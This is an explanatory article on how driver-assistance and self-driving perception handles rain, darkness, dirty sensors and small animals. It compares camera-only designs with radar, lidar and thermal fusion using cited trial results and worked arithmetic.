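Tesla has given NHTSA a presentation on photon counting that includes data from low visibility. Tesla asked the agency to withhold the presentation from the public in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), so outsiders cannot check the claim against that evidence. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for all its tests of the technique in reduced visibility, and to assess whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash.

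### Keeping the glass clear

The car's wipers clear the glass in front of a camera mounted behind the windscreen. In rain of 100 mm/h on the glass, with 1 mm drops and a stroke every second, the small patch in front of the lens has at least part of a drop on it about a fifth of the time. With a stroke every two seconds, that rises to a third. Running the wipers faster than the driver would choose is therefore a simple remedy, as is replacing worn blades. Cameras on the sides and rear usually have no wiper.

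Water-repellent coatings make drops bead up so that air can push them off, which works better at high speed than in a traffic jam. Water-attracting coatings spread the drops into a film, which distorts the image less if it is even. Sabry and colleagues consider both only partial solutions, and note that spray-on repellents need frequent reapplication. They also describe an ultrasonic cleaner that shakes drops off by vibrating the lens, but it costs over 100 euros and serves only one camera.

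Heating works well against mist and frost. Evaporating a film of mist 0.01 mm thick from 10 square centimetres of glass takes about 25 joules, which a 5-watt heater supplies in five seconds if all the heat goes into the water. Evaporating rain as it lands on the same area at 50 mm/h would take 34 watts, so clearing heavy rain still requires a wiper or moving air.

Sabry and colleagues built an air-jet system for less than 100 euros. A blower pushes air through half-inch tubing, which branches to the cameras and ends in a flat nozzle beside each lens. The nozzle sends a curtain of air across the glass. They tested the system on one exposed camera in December rain, using the small object detector YOLOv4-tiny.

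| Condition | Frames with the pedestrian detected |
|---|---|
| Dry | 100% |
| Rain, no air | 8.3% |
| Rain, with air | 41.6% |

The air recovered just over a third of the detections lost to rain, and the detector still missed the pedestrian in most frames. Even so, the air could let a car react much sooner. Suppose the software needs three detections in a row before it acts, the camera runs at 30 frames per second, and each frame is independent. The software would wait about a minute on average without the air and 0.7 seconds with it. Real misses come in clusters, so the true waits would differ.

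A better design might recover more. The blower can move 12 cubic metres of air a minute at up to 338 km/h, but a half-inch tube carries only about 6% of that volume at that speed. Sabry and colleagues plan to improve the airflow. They don't report the blower's power use or noise. A camera behind a well-wiped windscreen would gain much less from the blower.

### Cars with dirty or damaged sensors

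Unlike rain, scratches, tree sap and poor repairs can stay for years. For NHTSA's December 2025 study, Stowe and colleagues imitated such damage by placing panels in front of the sensors, using sandblasted, tinted or coated plastic for cameras. Most panels did not change the greatest distance at which a test camera detected another car. But with a light, medium or heavy coat of shellac on the panel, the camera detected nothing in three of the four driving manoeuvres.

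The team then drove three production cars towards a soft dummy car at 40 km/h. All three combined a camera with radar, and the team degraded only the radar.

| Car | Emergency braking with a degraded radar | Warning of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Failed with the worse panels | After about 15 minutes |
| Car 2 | Worked every time | Never |
| Car 3 | Worked every time | During the tests |

The warnings did not match performance very well. Car 3 reported a fault although its emergency braking still worked. Car 1 took about 15 minutes to report a problem and switch off emergency braking and cruise control, even though the panel fitted for the test had already stopped its emergency braking from working. At 50 km/h, a driver would cover about 12 kilometres in that time without knowing that emergency braking had failed. Adaptive cruise control engaged on all three cars in every degraded run.

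These braking results can't show what a camera-only car would do with a dirty camera. The lane-keeping tests are more relevant because the team degraded the camera itself. Tint, sealant and shellac greatly reduced Car 1's ability to detect lane markings, though it had missed the dashed left line about 60% of the time even with a clear view. Car 3 performed better, but it did worse with light and medium shellac than with heavy shellac. The heavy coat had fewer air bubbles, so it probably distorted the light less. A self-check that measured only how much light gets through could therefore give a wrong estimate of the damage. The team tested each condition only once.

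### Training and image clean-up

Retraining a detector on night and rain images doesn't slow it down on the road. It should help most with detectors like those Mahin and colleagues tested, which were trained only on clear daytime scenes. The gains depend on how realistic the training images are.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, summarise several trials in fog. Training on artificial fog raised one detector's AP for cars from 0.305 to 0.353, measured on only 33 real images. Another method, DA-Detect, raised AP from 0.23 to 0.42 in artificial fog. When Taylor and colleagues tried it on real fog, it scored 0.204, slightly below the comparison detector's 0.214. A carmaker with plenty of real footage from bad weather therefore has an advantage that training on artificial weather may not match.

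Another approach is to clean up the image before detection. Image-Adaptive YOLO uses a small network, trained together with the detector, to choose defogging, colour and sharpening filters for each image. On real foggy images, average precision rose from 0.288 to 0.371. Retraining the ordinary detector on the same data raised it only to 0.308, so the filters accounted for most of the gain.

Filters that make pictures look better to people can make detection worse. Wang and colleagues tested two methods that turn raw data into pleasant pictures. On LOD's low-light photographs, both scored lower than raw data (0.54 and 0.57, against 0.585). On artificially darkened photographs from another dataset, one of them cut AP from 0.80 to 0.71. In one example scene, both methods brightened dark areas, but the detector then labelled trees as traffic cones. The camera's own processed picture had better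 colours and sharper edges, yet the detector missed most of the small objects in it.

Brightening a dark image multiplies the signal and the noise by the same amount. People need the brighter image because a nearly black screen is hard to see, but a network can multiply small numbers itself. Noise reduction can remove useful detail, such as the faint edge of a coat.

Rain removal did better in the ProvRain trial, where it made early warnings of oncoming headlamps more reliable, though the software ran more slowly. The risk is greater with a large drop on the glass, because the software has to fill in what the drop hides and can erase a pedestrian by replacing them with road.

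Using several frames is safer in this respect, because each frame adds real measurements, but it takes time and can't remove a drop that stays on the glass.

### Detecting poor visibility

A car's software needs to detect when these remedies are not enough. It can check for signs such as blurred edges, a patch that stays the same while the scene moves, or lane markings that disappear sooner than expected. It can also compare images from cameras with overlapping views, or treat fast wipers as a sign of heavy rain. NHTSA has asked Tesla about an update called the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and Electrek (2026) interprets such questions as an attempt to find out how the software determines that the cameras no longer provide a usable view.

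Another approach monitors the detector's own uncertainty, because falling confidence in the vehicles it is tracking may mean that visibility is getting worse. But as Taylor and colleagues note, the software gets no confidence score for a pedestrian it never detected. They cite a detector designed to estimate its own reliability. When researchers tested it on a new dataset, only 13% of its detections were false, but it missed 58% of objects. In another study they cite, researchers made confidence scores more accurate in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately in those conditions.

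### Setting the threshold by weather

Instead of trying to count misses on the road, Taylor and colleagues measure them beforehand on labelled images from each kind of weather. They then choose a confidence threshold that keeps the expected share of missed objects within a budget. Their baseline method, called conformal risk control, calculates

adjusted miss share = (n × average miss share + 1) / (n + 1)

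where n is the number of labelled images. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the detector will miss everything in the next image. The method picks the highest threshold at which the adjusted share is within the budget.

Suppose an engineer has 99 images of rainy nights, each showing five road users, and a budget of 20%. The figures in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Average miss share | Adjusted miss share | False alarms per image |
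|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 36% | 36.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 27% | 27.7% | 2 |
| 0.10 | 21% | 21.8% | 12 |
| 0.05 | 19% | 19.8% | 40 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 15.9% | 150 |

The method chooses a threshold of 0.05. For every ten images, this avoids one miss but adds 280 false alarms compared with 0.10. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose a second method, in which the designer states how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If the designer accepts 10, the best threshold in the table is 0.25, which misses 27% and exceeds the limit on misses. No setting satisfies both the limit on misses and the designer's limit on false alarms, so meeting both would require a better image or detector.

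Lowering a detector's threshold reduces missed objects but increases false alarms. On a set of traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds kept misses just under 20% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On American dashcam images, a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night, and reducing that to 20% produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Tracking would remove many of these, but a car could not brake for all the rest. The result is more useful as a warning that the detector is not good enough for the car's speed at night.

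The guarantee holds only if the images on the road resemble the labelled ones. It can fail if the rain is heavier, the lens is dirty or the car has a different camera. It also fails if the software misidentifies the weather, and Taylor and colleagues' attempts to identify fog from camera images did not work. Some budgets cannot be met at any threshold, because the detector never found 11 to 18% of the objects.

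Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the average miss rate across all road users. In a scene with eight cars and two pedestrians, a detector that misses both pedestrians is still within a 20% limit. The detector may also miss the same person in frame after frame. A carmaker would need a separate limit for pedestrians, and preferably one for each range of distances.

### Slowing, handing over or refusing to drive

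The simplest response to poor visibility is to slow down until the car can stop within the distance it can reliably see. On a wet road, with a 1-second reaction time, the car can travel at about 85 km/h if it can see 80 metres ahead and 56 km/h if it can see 40 metres. Slowing from 85 to 56 km/h at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes 4 seconds and 79 metres, so the car should start slowing before the range has fallen to 40 metres. Lower speed also reduces the amount of rain that hits the windscreen.

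Slowing down is one of the few responses that also help small animals. In the optics example, if a camera needs 20 pixels to recognise a cat, it can do so from about 26 metres. To stop within that distance on a wet road, the car could travel at no more than 43 km/h, and it would have to go slower still if the cat were too dark to detect at that range.

A supervised system can hand control to the driver, but if the driver needs 5 seconds to take over at 85 km/h, the car travels 118 metres first. The car should therefore slow down while it sounds the alert. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, alerts came late or not at all. The agency has asked the company how long its software takes to recognise each kind of poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage, and whether the car brakes or slows when the software disengages.

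Switching off emergency braking makes less sense. A system that detects only half of pedestrians in heavy rain still protects some of them, provided it doesn't brake too often for reflections. The car should warn the driver that the system is working less well, but keep the system on.

A driverless car cannot hand control to a driver, and stopping in a traffic lane in heavy rain risks a collision from behind, so it has to slow early enough to reach a safe place to stop. An operator can also keep its cars parked when forecasters expect a storm, though it loses those trips. A lower speed limit on unlit roads is more practical than refusing to drive in the dark, which would keep the cars off the road every night.

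## Trials of adding radar, lidar or thermal cameras

A camera-only car has to slow down when its cameras don't work well enough in the dark or in rain. A second type of sensor might let it keep its speed, but only if the software uses the extra data well.

### Combining data, features or detections

Software can combine the raw data from a car's camera and lidar by matching each lidar point to a pixel, so that some pixels have a distance as well as a colour. If the points are matched to the right pixels, this preserves faint evidence from both sensors, such as weak signals from a pedestrian walking along a dark verge.

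Many recent research systems combine learned features instead. One network processes the image and another the lidar points, and each produces a grid of numbers describing what may be in each part of the scene. The software lays both grids over the same overhead map of the road, and a third network looks for objects in the combined grid.

The simplest approach is to give each sensor its own detector and then match up the detections. Engineers can test each detector separately, and a fault in one sensor does not corrupt the other's results. But a pedestrian who produces only a weak signal in each sensor may fall below both detectors' confidence thresholds and be missed.

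Some designs use the second sensor only to refine the first sensor's detections. *CLOCs-R* (2026) describes an early example, CenterFusion, which attaches radar echoes to objects that the camera has already found. On nuScenes, this raised a score that combines average precision (AP) with errors in position and speed from 40.0 to 44.9. AP itself barely rose, because the design could not detect pedestrians that the camera had missed.

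### The arithmetic of a second sensor

If two sensors each miss 10% of pedestrians and their misses are unrelated, a car that brakes when either sensor detects someone would miss 1% of pedestrians (10% × 10%), while a car that brakes only when both do would miss 19%.

Different sensors' misses are usually related, because heavy rain degrades most sensors at once. In the table, which uses invented figures, each sensor still misses 10% overall, but most of the misses happen in rain.

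| Conditions | Each sensor misses | Missed if either sensor is enough | Missed if both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (80% of pedestrians) | 2.5% | 0.06% | 5% |
| Heavy rain (20%) | 40% | 16% | 64% |
| All | 10% | 3.3% | 17% |

The second sensor still removes two-thirds of the misses, but not nine-tenths, and nearly all of those that remain are in the rain.

Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms. A sensor that runs at 30 frames per second and raises one false alarm per thousand frames would raise 108 an hour. If the two sensors' errors are unrelated, both would raise a false alarm in the same frame only about once every nine hours.

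Software can do better than either rule by weighing the camera's score together with the radar's result. In the earlier threshold example, a camera gave 0.4 to a real pedestrian and 0.45 to a reflection on wet asphalt, so no threshold could accept the pedestrian and reject the reflection. Suppose a radar returns an echo from 80% of pedestrians and from 8% of empty spots. If the camera's scores are true probabilities, an echo raises the pedestrian's score from 40% to 87%, and the lack of one lowers the reflection's from 45% to 15%. A threshold of 0.5 then accepts the pedestrian and rejects the reflection.

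### Thermal cameras and people at night

Thermal cameras used in the dark give the clearest gain of any added sensor. *Strip-Fusion* compares colour, thermal and combined images on KAIST, the dataset of paired street images. The first two rows of the table both use the YOLOv5 detector design. The day and night columns give log-average miss rates for people at least 55 pixels tall and no more than partly hidden. The last column gives the rates for heavily hidden people of any size.

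| Input | Day | Night | Heavily hidden, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 19% | 31% | 64% |
| Thermal camera | 25% | 16% | 66% |
| Both, single frame | 9% | 4% | 47% |

Switching from colour to thermal cameras halved the misses at night but increased them by day. Combining the two did better than either alone, though the combined network is also larger and more complex, so the added sensor may not explain all of the improvement.

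If the misses were unrelated, the combined network would miss 31% of 16% at night, or 5%, which is about what it did miss. The same calculation for daytime also gives 5%, but the combined network missed 9%. The comparison is only loose because a log-average miss rate is not a simple probability.

As the geometry would suggest, thermal images alone did not help with heavily hidden people. The combined network did better, and using three frames cut the rate further, to 41%. But it ran at only 2.7 frames per second on those sequences, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 5 metres between results. *Strip-Fusion* has no separate results for rain.

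Thermal cameras can also help cars that don't carry them. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) uses thermal cameras to label people in colour images taken in low light, so that a detector can learn from pedestrians human annotators would overlook. It also cites a method that trains a colour-only detector using thermal images. The colour camera would still capture no more light, but a maker could fit thermal cameras to a few test cars and use their images to improve the software in all the others.

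### Gated cameras, lidar and radar at long range

A gated camera sends out a flash of infrared light and opens its shutter a fraction of a microsecond later, when light from a chosen distance returns. The delay keeps out most of the light that nearby raindrops or fog scatter back, and it also indicates distance.

*SAMFusion* (2025) adds such a camera and a radar to a colour camera and a lidar. The tests use 1,941 scenes from northern Europe, 895 of them at night. The table gives average precision (AP) for pedestrians on a scale of 0 to 100.

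| Sensors | Day, 50–80 m | Night, 30–50 m | Night, 50–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, lidar | 28.6 | 61.1 | 20.8 |
| Gated, lidar | 26.9 | 63.3 | 22.1 |
| Colour, lidar, radar | 35.0 | 66.0 | 21.0 |
| Gated, lidar, radar | 32.2 | 67.1 | 24.4 |
| All four | 35.6 | 67.2 | 26.9 |

Radar added 6 points at the longest range by day but almost nothing at that range at night, even though radar works without light. It added 5 points at night between 30 and 50 metres. The versions with radar also used it to generate the network's initial estimates, so this change in method may account for part of the gain. The gated camera helped most at night, when it added 6 points at the longest range to a system that already had the other three sensors.

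None of these versions is camera-only, but *SAMFusion* also includes older single-sensor detectors. At 30 to 50 metres at night, a one-camera detector scored 6, a stereo camera 22 and a lidar 48. The scoring requires an accurate position in three dimensions. A box of the right size, 0.6 metres deep, counts as a miss if the detector places it half a metre too far away. At 40 metres that is an error of about 1%, which would make no difference to braking. The large gap in scores therefore reflects how much better lidar is at measuring distance and doesn't show how many pedestrians a camera fails to notice.

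In snow, the four-sensor network in *SAMFusion* scored 41 for pedestrians at 50 to 80 metres, and the best combination of camera and lidar scored 26. In fog, the scores were 34 and 17. The paper gives no separate score for rain.

### Lidar and imaging radar in rain

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, give figures for rain, but only for saloon cars. They used K-Radar, a dataset recorded with a camera, a lidar and an imaging radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. The table shows AP for locating cars on a map of the road. The first four rows compare two existing networks with and without lidar.

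| Network and sensors | Normal weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| CRN, camera and radar | 39.9 | 40.0 |
| CRN, lidar added | 71.1 | 67.1 |
| RobuRCDet, camera and radar | 46.9 | 40.9 |
| RobuRCDet, lidar added | 62.2 | 58.3 |
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 76.8 | 78.2 |
| L4DR, camera added | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| L4DR, camera added with a reliability check | 82.0 | 82.6 |

Lidar raised the score by 17 to 27 points in rain, although rain shortens its range considerably. Adding a camera to lidar and radar raised it by only 1 to 4 points. A camera's main strength is recognising what an object is, which matters little in a test where every target is a saloon. The two camera-and-radar networks also ran without the radar's height measurements, which their designs don't accept, and this may have widened the gap.

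There is less evidence on how much radar helps detect pedestrians in bad weather. *DinoRADE* (2026) combines imaging radar with a camera and reaches an average precision (AP) of 51% for pedestrians in fog. Adding the camera to the radar helped most in good weather. *REOcc* (2025) shows a night scene in which a camera and radar together detected a motorcycle and pedestrians who are barely visible in the images, but one chosen scene cannot show how often this happens.

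Simple fusion can also make detection worse in rain. *CLOCs-R* summarises a trial on the aiMotive dataset, which has all three types of sensor. Fusion raised night-time AP from 0.464 to 0.550 beyond 75 metres, but results got worse in rain.

### How strongly a dog reflects radar

Engineers measure how strongly a target reflects radar by its radar cross-section, the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same signal. ETSI's *Short Range Devices (SRD) and Ultra Wide Band (UWB)* (2023), a European technical specification, lists values for the band that car radars use. An adult averages 0.19 to 0.29 square metres and a child 0.07. In dry air, detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, so a radar should detect a child at about three-quarters of its range for an adult. When echoes from raindrops limit detection, the proportion is closer to half.

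ETSI lists no animals, but the chip maker Texas Instruments has tested radar on two dogs. In *mmWave Radar Sensors*, Nguyen (2018) describes placing motionless targets in front of a small development radar in open spaces such as an empty car park, and moving them back in steps until the radar no longer detected them.

| Target | Farthest step at which the radar detected it |
|---|---|
| Person | 40 m |
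| Drinks can | 30 m |
| Large dog | 10 m |
| Cup of coffee | 10 m |
| Small dog | 5 m |

The radar detected the can more easily than either dog because metal reflects radar well. A radar sensitive enough to find a small dog at a useful distance would also detect a lot of litter.

A car's front radar has a longer range than this small board. If it could detect a person at 100 metres, the same proportions would let it detect a large dog at 17 to 50 metres and a small one at 8 to 25, allowing for the gaps between the distances Nguyen tested. A car doing 50 km/h needs 26 metres to stop on a dry road, so even at 25 metres the radar would detect the small dog slightly too late for the car to stop in time.

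This may be too pessimistic. A cat seen from the side has roughly an eighth of an adult's area. If its radar cross-section were smaller by the same proportion, a radar would detect it at about 60% of the range for an adult. The range for Nguyen's dogs was a much smaller fraction of the adult range, perhaps because echoes that bounce off the ground can cancel the direct echo from a low target. Nguyen tested only one dog of each size, so this is limited evidence.

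Radar can pick out a moving animal more easily because it can separate the animal's echo from those of the road. *Time-Frequency Spectral Signature of Limb Movements and Height Estimation* shows that a walking dog's legs produce a different pattern of speeds from a person's limbs. An animal sitting still in the road produces no such pattern, and the software may discount its echo, as it may discount the echo of a stopped car.

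Adding more radars can also help. De Mattos, Brante and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Small Animal Detection Using Multiple Millimeter-Wave Radars and Data Fusion*, tracked a person and a small animal indoors. One radar without tracking software detected them 46% of the time, and four radars with tracking 97%. With a single radar, the few echoes from the animal could look like noise. Radars in a room can surround an animal, but four radars on a car would all face it from nearly the same side.

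### How many lidar points land on a cat

A lidar measures distance along separate beams, so a small or distant target may get only a few points. The table is based on a beam spacing of 0.1 degrees horizontally and 0.2 degrees vertically, which is fairly fine. At 30 metres, the points are 5 cm apart across the road and 10 cm apart vertically. Each target is assumed to fill half of the box around it, as in the optics calculations.

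| Target | Points at 30 m | Points at 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 78 | 19 |
| Large dog, 0.8 m long and 0.5 m tall | 36 | 9 |
| Cat | 10 | 3 |

In the Ingolstadt rain tests, a detection counted only if the lidar returned at least ten points from the pedestrian dummy. A cat at 30 metres returns ten points in dry weather, so losing even one to rain would put it below that threshold. At 60 metres it returns three points, which could equally come from a clump of leaves.

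But a lidar would show, by day or night, that the ten points are above the road. For braking from 50 km/h, it may be enough to detect something solid 30 metres ahead. Repeated scans also add points as the car approaches.

### A warm animal on a wet road

Fur keeps heat in, so the outside of a cat's coat is much cooler than its body. Suppose the coat is 5 °C warmer than the road on a cold, dry night and 2 °C warmer when soaked. Even a cheap thermal sensor with noise of 0.09 °C per pixel would record these differences at about 56 and 22 times its noise. For an ordinary camera, the difference between a dark coat and a hedge, lit by headlamps at 60 metres, is about 0.3 times the noise per pixel. The thermal sensor can lose its advantage on a warm evening because asphalt stays hot after sunset.

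Resolution is more of a problem than heat. In the thermal camera from Jobert and colleagues' trials, a cat at 60 metres would be about 5 pixels high. *Recognising wild animals on roads* (Schneider, Mantz and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that a warm target must cover at least 3 by 3 pixels for a reliable measurement. The cat meets that minimum, so it should appear as a warm spot, but it would cover too few pixels for the software to recognise it. The software could slow the car for any warm spot in its path, but it would then also slow for some warm drain covers.

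Rain in the air affects a thermal camera about as much as an ordinary one, because raindrops are far larger than the wavelengths either camera detects. Water on the lens is worse, because a film a twentieth of a millimetre thick absorbs about 96% of the heat radiation a thermal camera detects. Ordinary windscreen glass also blocks that radiation, so carmakers usually mount the camera outside, where no wiper reaches it, unless they build a special window into the windscreen.

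Most field results so far are for large animals. Schneider and colleagues tested thermal sensors and radars for roadside posts in German wildlife parks. They detected deer at up to 30 metres, and their image-recognition software found 84% of the deer in its test images. Most of the deer it missed were more than 20 metres away or largely hidden by vegetation. The researchers say smaller animals need further research.

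Suitable training images are scarce, so *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* (2026) converts 514 ordinary animal photographs into artificial thermal ones. Because ordinary photographs don't record temperature, the software has to estimate which parts of the animal are warm. A detector trained on these images still needs testing on real animals in cold, wet conditions.

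No published experiment appears to have compared the same car's detection of cats or small dogs with and without an added sensor.

### Misalignment and false echoes

Fusion depends on knowing exactly which way each sensor faces. If a knock turns a lidar by half a degree relative to the example camera, its points shift by about 18 pixels in the image. An adult at 60 metres is only 17 pixels wide, so the lidar points from that person would all land on the background. Timing errors have a similar effect. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second and the two sensors record 50 milliseconds apart, their views differ by one degree.

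CVC-14, the other dataset in *Strip-Fusion*, has poorly aligned cameras. The thermal detector missed 63% of pedestrians at night on CVC-14, compared with 16% on KAIST. The scoring uses boxes drawn on the visible-light images, so the detector may have found many of the missed people but placed them slightly away from their boxes.

Software can tolerate small alignment errors between sensors. During training, Park and colleagues matched each lidar or radar feature to the most similar image feature within a small window, which raised L4DR's overall score from 80.2 to 82.0. With a wider window, the score fell to 79.4 because features began to match the wrong parts of the scene.

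Rain also makes sensors detect objects that don't exist, as it did with the radar in the Ingolstadt hall. *Seeing in the rain* (Grant, 2022) quotes Valentina Donzella of the University of Warwick, whose group found that raindrops produce false lidar points too. A camera can help reject these false detections if it has a clear view of the same spot.

### When one sensor fails

A network that combines sensors learns from its training scenes how much to rely on each one. If the camera's view was nearly always clear in those scenes, the network may keep relying on the camera when its view is not clear. Park and colleagues sorted K-Radar's recordings by how much snow, rain or fog blocked the camera's view, and tested two lidar-and-radar networks with and without the camera.

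| Network | Clear image | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR without camera | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with camera and reliability check | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF without camera | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF with camera and reliability check | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

A fully blocked camera did more harm than no camera, and cost 3D-LRF a third of its score. The reliability check prevented nearly all of this. It estimates a reliability R between 0 and 1 for each part of the image and multiplies the camera's features there by

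0.2 + 0.8R

so a useless patch keeps a fifth of its influence and a clear patch keeps all of it. To train the check, Park and colleagues labelled images as clean, partly blocked or fully blocked. When they left out these labels and let the network work out reliability for itself, L4DR did worse than with no check at all (76.4 compared with 78.6).

*IAF-Net* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that finds the road surface using a camera and depth measurements, and relies more on depth as the scene gets darker. In a test with part of the training data, this adjustment improved the score by only 0.7 percentage points. Brightness is also a poor guide to the camera's reliability in daytime rain, when the image can be bright but useless.

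The same trouble can also start with a failed radar or lidar, as it did with one production car's degraded radar in the NHTSA study. Engineers can train a network on scenes with one sensor switched off so that it learns to work without that sensor. Without this training, a car with two sensors may perform worse after a fault than a car designed to use only one.

### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk has long argued that cameras and neural networks should be enough for driving because roads are designed for eyes and brains. The argument is good for ordinary driving but weaker for night driving, because a car meant to be safer than a person may need to detect what a person would miss. Most fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night.

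Musk's second argument, which he made on X in August 2025, is that lidar and radar reduce safety because it is unclear which sensor to trust when they disagree with the cameras. He said Tesla had turned off its cars' radars to make them safer. The K-Radar results partly support him, since they show that adding a sensor can make detection worse. But the camera caused the confusion there, and a reliability check removed most of the harm. A poor combination of sensors can perform worse than a good camera system, as the Subaru's result in the IIHS clothing study suggests, but that is a reason to combine sensors carefully.

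Cost is a more persuasive argument. At a Tesla event in 2019, Musk called lidar expensive and unnecessary. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work when it dropped radar, has pointed out that every extra sensor needs its own supplier, calibration and software. A cheaper, less effective system can prevent more crashes if more cars have it. For example, a system that prevents 25% of pedestrian crashes in 90% of cars prevents more than one that prevents 40% in half of them. The argument is weaker if the law requires good night-time braking on every new car, as the American rule eventually would, and for robotaxis, which can spread the price of a lidar over many thousands of trips.

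Tesla also argues that its millions of cars supply training examples that no small test fleet could collect. These should help the cars recognize rare sights, such as a fox at the roadside or a pedestrian in reflective strips, but they cannot restore contrast that never reached the sensor. A large fleet with cheap radar could collect examples too, so the advantage comes from the number of cars and only indirectly from leaving sensors out.

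### The case for several sensors

Companies that use several types of sensor argue that the strengths of one can cover the weaknesses of another. Grant quotes Mark Sandoval of the lidar maker Ouster, who says that "sensor redundancy is key" and that cameras lack depth perception and struggle at night and in bad weather. Ryan McMichael makes a similar case for the robotaxi company Zoox, whose cars use thermal cameras in addition to the usual cameras, radar and lidar.

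The experiments most strongly support the claim about distance. Lidar greatly improved scores that depend on accurate positions, in both rain and dry weather. A stereo camera also measures distance directly, so lidar's advantage is greater accuracy, and an error of one metre at 60 metres seldom matters for braking.

There is also good evidence that thermal cameras and radar depend little on light. At night, the same detector missed half as many pedestrians in thermal images as in colour ones, and darkness hardly affected the radar in the IDIADA tests. However, some camera-only cars can stop for an adult on a dark, dry road at 40 km/h. The extra sensors should help more at higher speeds and with people beyond the reach of dipped headlamps.

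Lidar lost about 40% of its range in the Virginia rain tests, although Sandoval says that water does not obscure its signal, even with drops on the sensor. In 2022, Donzella told Grant that even combined sensors could not properly support a driver in heavy rain, and recommended that cars also slow down. Newer networks do better, but no trial has shown that several sensors make it safe to drive at full speed in a downpour.

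Adding a second sensor does not provide redundancy if the car brakes only when both sensors detect a hazard. Radar, lidar and thermal cameras cannot see directly through a van, although radar can sometimes pick up an echo that has bounced around one.

### Carmakers' choices in 2025 and 2026

Some carmakers have added sensors, while others have removed them. The Chinese company Xpeng left lidar out of its updated G6 and G9 in March 2025 but kept radar, so these cars are not camera-only. Volvo dropped lidar from the EX90 for the 2026 model year and blamed its supplier, Luminar, for failing to meet its contract, so the decision is weak evidence of how well lidar detects pedestrians.

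In December 2025, Rivian announced that its R2 would gain a lidar from late 2026. Subaru added forward radar to its most expensive Outbacks. In February 2025, BYD split its range, with lidar on more expensive cars and cameras and radar on cheaper ones. Tesla's Cybercab has neither lidar nor radar, which makes it the clearest test of camera-only driving among these companies' new cars.
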